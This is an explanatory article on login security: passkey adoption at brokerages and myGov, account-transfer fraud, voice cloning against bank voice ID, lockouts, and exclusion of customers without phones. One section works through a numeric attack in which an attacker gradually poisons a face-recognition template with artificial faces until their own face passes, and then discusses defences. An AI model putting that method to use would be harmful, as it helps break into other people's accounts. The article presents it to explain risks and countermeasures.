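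Many companies also keep the old login. In an August 2026 letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren list seven US brokerages that support passkeys but do not require them and still accept weaker methods. Japan's financial regulators, by contrast, ordered securities firms to make passkeys mandatory for customer accounts by July 1, 2026.

The same letter describes a fraud in which a criminal opens an account in the victim's name at another brokerage and asks it to transfer the victim's investments there. The victim's own brokerage has one business day to object and doesn't have to ask the customer, so a stronger login there wouldn't prevent the fraud. The senators want customers to approve such transfers while logged in to the account the investments are leaving.

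Australia has made more progress in phasing out password sign-in. By the end of 2024, more than 500,000 users of the government portal myGov had a passkey, and more than 200,000 had turned off their password, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID, passkeys are transforming Australian government services*. More than half of passkey users therefore still had a password that a criminal could steal. Services Australia's *Security prompts helping keep myGov accounts secure* describes later prompts that encourage people with a passkey or Digital ID to turn off their password.

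### Updating the template

Faces change over time, so NIST permits a system to update its template with samples from successful logins. An attacker who logs in once could use these updates to gain lasting access.

Suppose a face recognition system accepts any sample within about 46 degrees of the template, which is a cosine cutoff of 0.7. After each login, it turns the template a tenth of the way towards the new sample. The attacker's own face is 80 degrees from the owner's, so it scores 0.17 and fails. The attacker instead submits artificial faces, each 45 degrees from the current template towards their own face. Each accepted face moves the template 4.5 degrees.

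After eight such logins, the template has moved 36 degrees, and the acceptance region has moved with it even though the threshold is unchanged. The attacker's unaltered face is now 44 degrees from the template and passes with a score of 0.72. The owner still passes with a score of 0.81 and notices no change.

The owner's logins pull the template back. If the owner logs in once after each artificial face, the attacker needs 14 faces instead of eight. If the owner logs in twice, the template never gets more than about 24 degrees from the owner, and the attack fails. Accounts that their owners seldom use are therefore the most exposed.

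As a defence, the system could also check every new sample against the original enrolment. At the same cutoff of 0.7, this only slows the attack, because the attacker can keep submitting a face 45 degrees from the original and again succeeds after 14 samples. Updating the template only from samples that score at least 0.87 against the original would stop the attack in this example, because the template could then move by at most 30 degrees. However, the template couldn't follow large genuine changes in a user's face, so some users would have to enrol again.

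An operator can also require the user to enter a passcode before the system updates the template. NIST requires a limit on how long a system may adapt, but it does not specify the time limit or how far the template may change. Comparing faces on the phone also reduces the risk, because the attacker would need repeated access to the device.

### Banks and voice identification

Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account* reports that in 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his Lloyds Bank account using a free voice-cloning service and five minutes of his own speech. A stricter cutoff is a poor defense against a good clone, because the clone may score as high as the customer does on a bad phone line.

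NIST banned voice comparison in July 2025. That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprints, according to Transaction Intelligence's *The Wake-up Call* (2025). Yet in mid-2026, Lloyds Bank's *Voice ID* page still explained how to enrol, and Chase's *Security as unique as your voice* told customers that the bank would automatically create a voiceprint when they called. The brokerage Schwab still asked callers to say a fixed passphrase. NIST's rules do not bind private banks, and a bank may combine the voice with other checks that it doesn't publicise.

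Amazon's Connect Voice ID service for call centres let customers set an acceptance threshold at any whole number from 0 to 100, according to AWS's *AuthenticationConfiguration*, much like the face services with their default of 70 or 80. AWS ended support for the service on May 20, 2026, and recommended another voice identification company to its customers, but did not cite voice cloning as a reason. By contrast, Microsoft's *Use voice biometrics to authenticate for increased security* (2026) announced a public preview of voice login for call centres from August 31, with one-time passwords as an optional addition. Under NIST's rules, a federal agency could not use the voice part.

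### Lockout, cost and exclusion

Every additional check also turns away some genuine users. If a liveness check refuses 4.8 percent of them and the face comparison independently refuses 5 percent, about 9.6 percent fail on the first attempt. A second attempt helps most of them, but someone with a bandaged face or a broken camera will fail every time. NIST's requirement of a non-biometric alternative is therefore essential, even though it gives attackers another route.

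Retry limits also let anyone who can submit attempts in another person's name lock that person out by deliberately using up the allowance. To make this less likely, NIST suggests longer waits as failures accumulate, tests for automated traffic, and checks for unusual locations or timing. With passkeys, a stranger can't cause such a lockout remotely, because the face check happens on the owner's phone.

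Extra factors mainly burden people without a suitable phone. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service considered a complaint from a Santander customer who had no mobile phone and did not bank online. She had previously used the bank's voice recognition but was unable to use it on April 3, 2025, two days before the deadline for that year's tax-free savings allowance. The bank later set up a security code for her. The ombudsman did not accept that the failure had made her miss the allowance, since she could have opened an account at any time that year, but noted that banks have to provide for customers who don't use such technology. A bank that withdraws voice identification because of cloning therefore needs a replacement that works over an ordinary landline. A security code that the customer reads out over the phone does not protect against a caller who pretends to be the bank.
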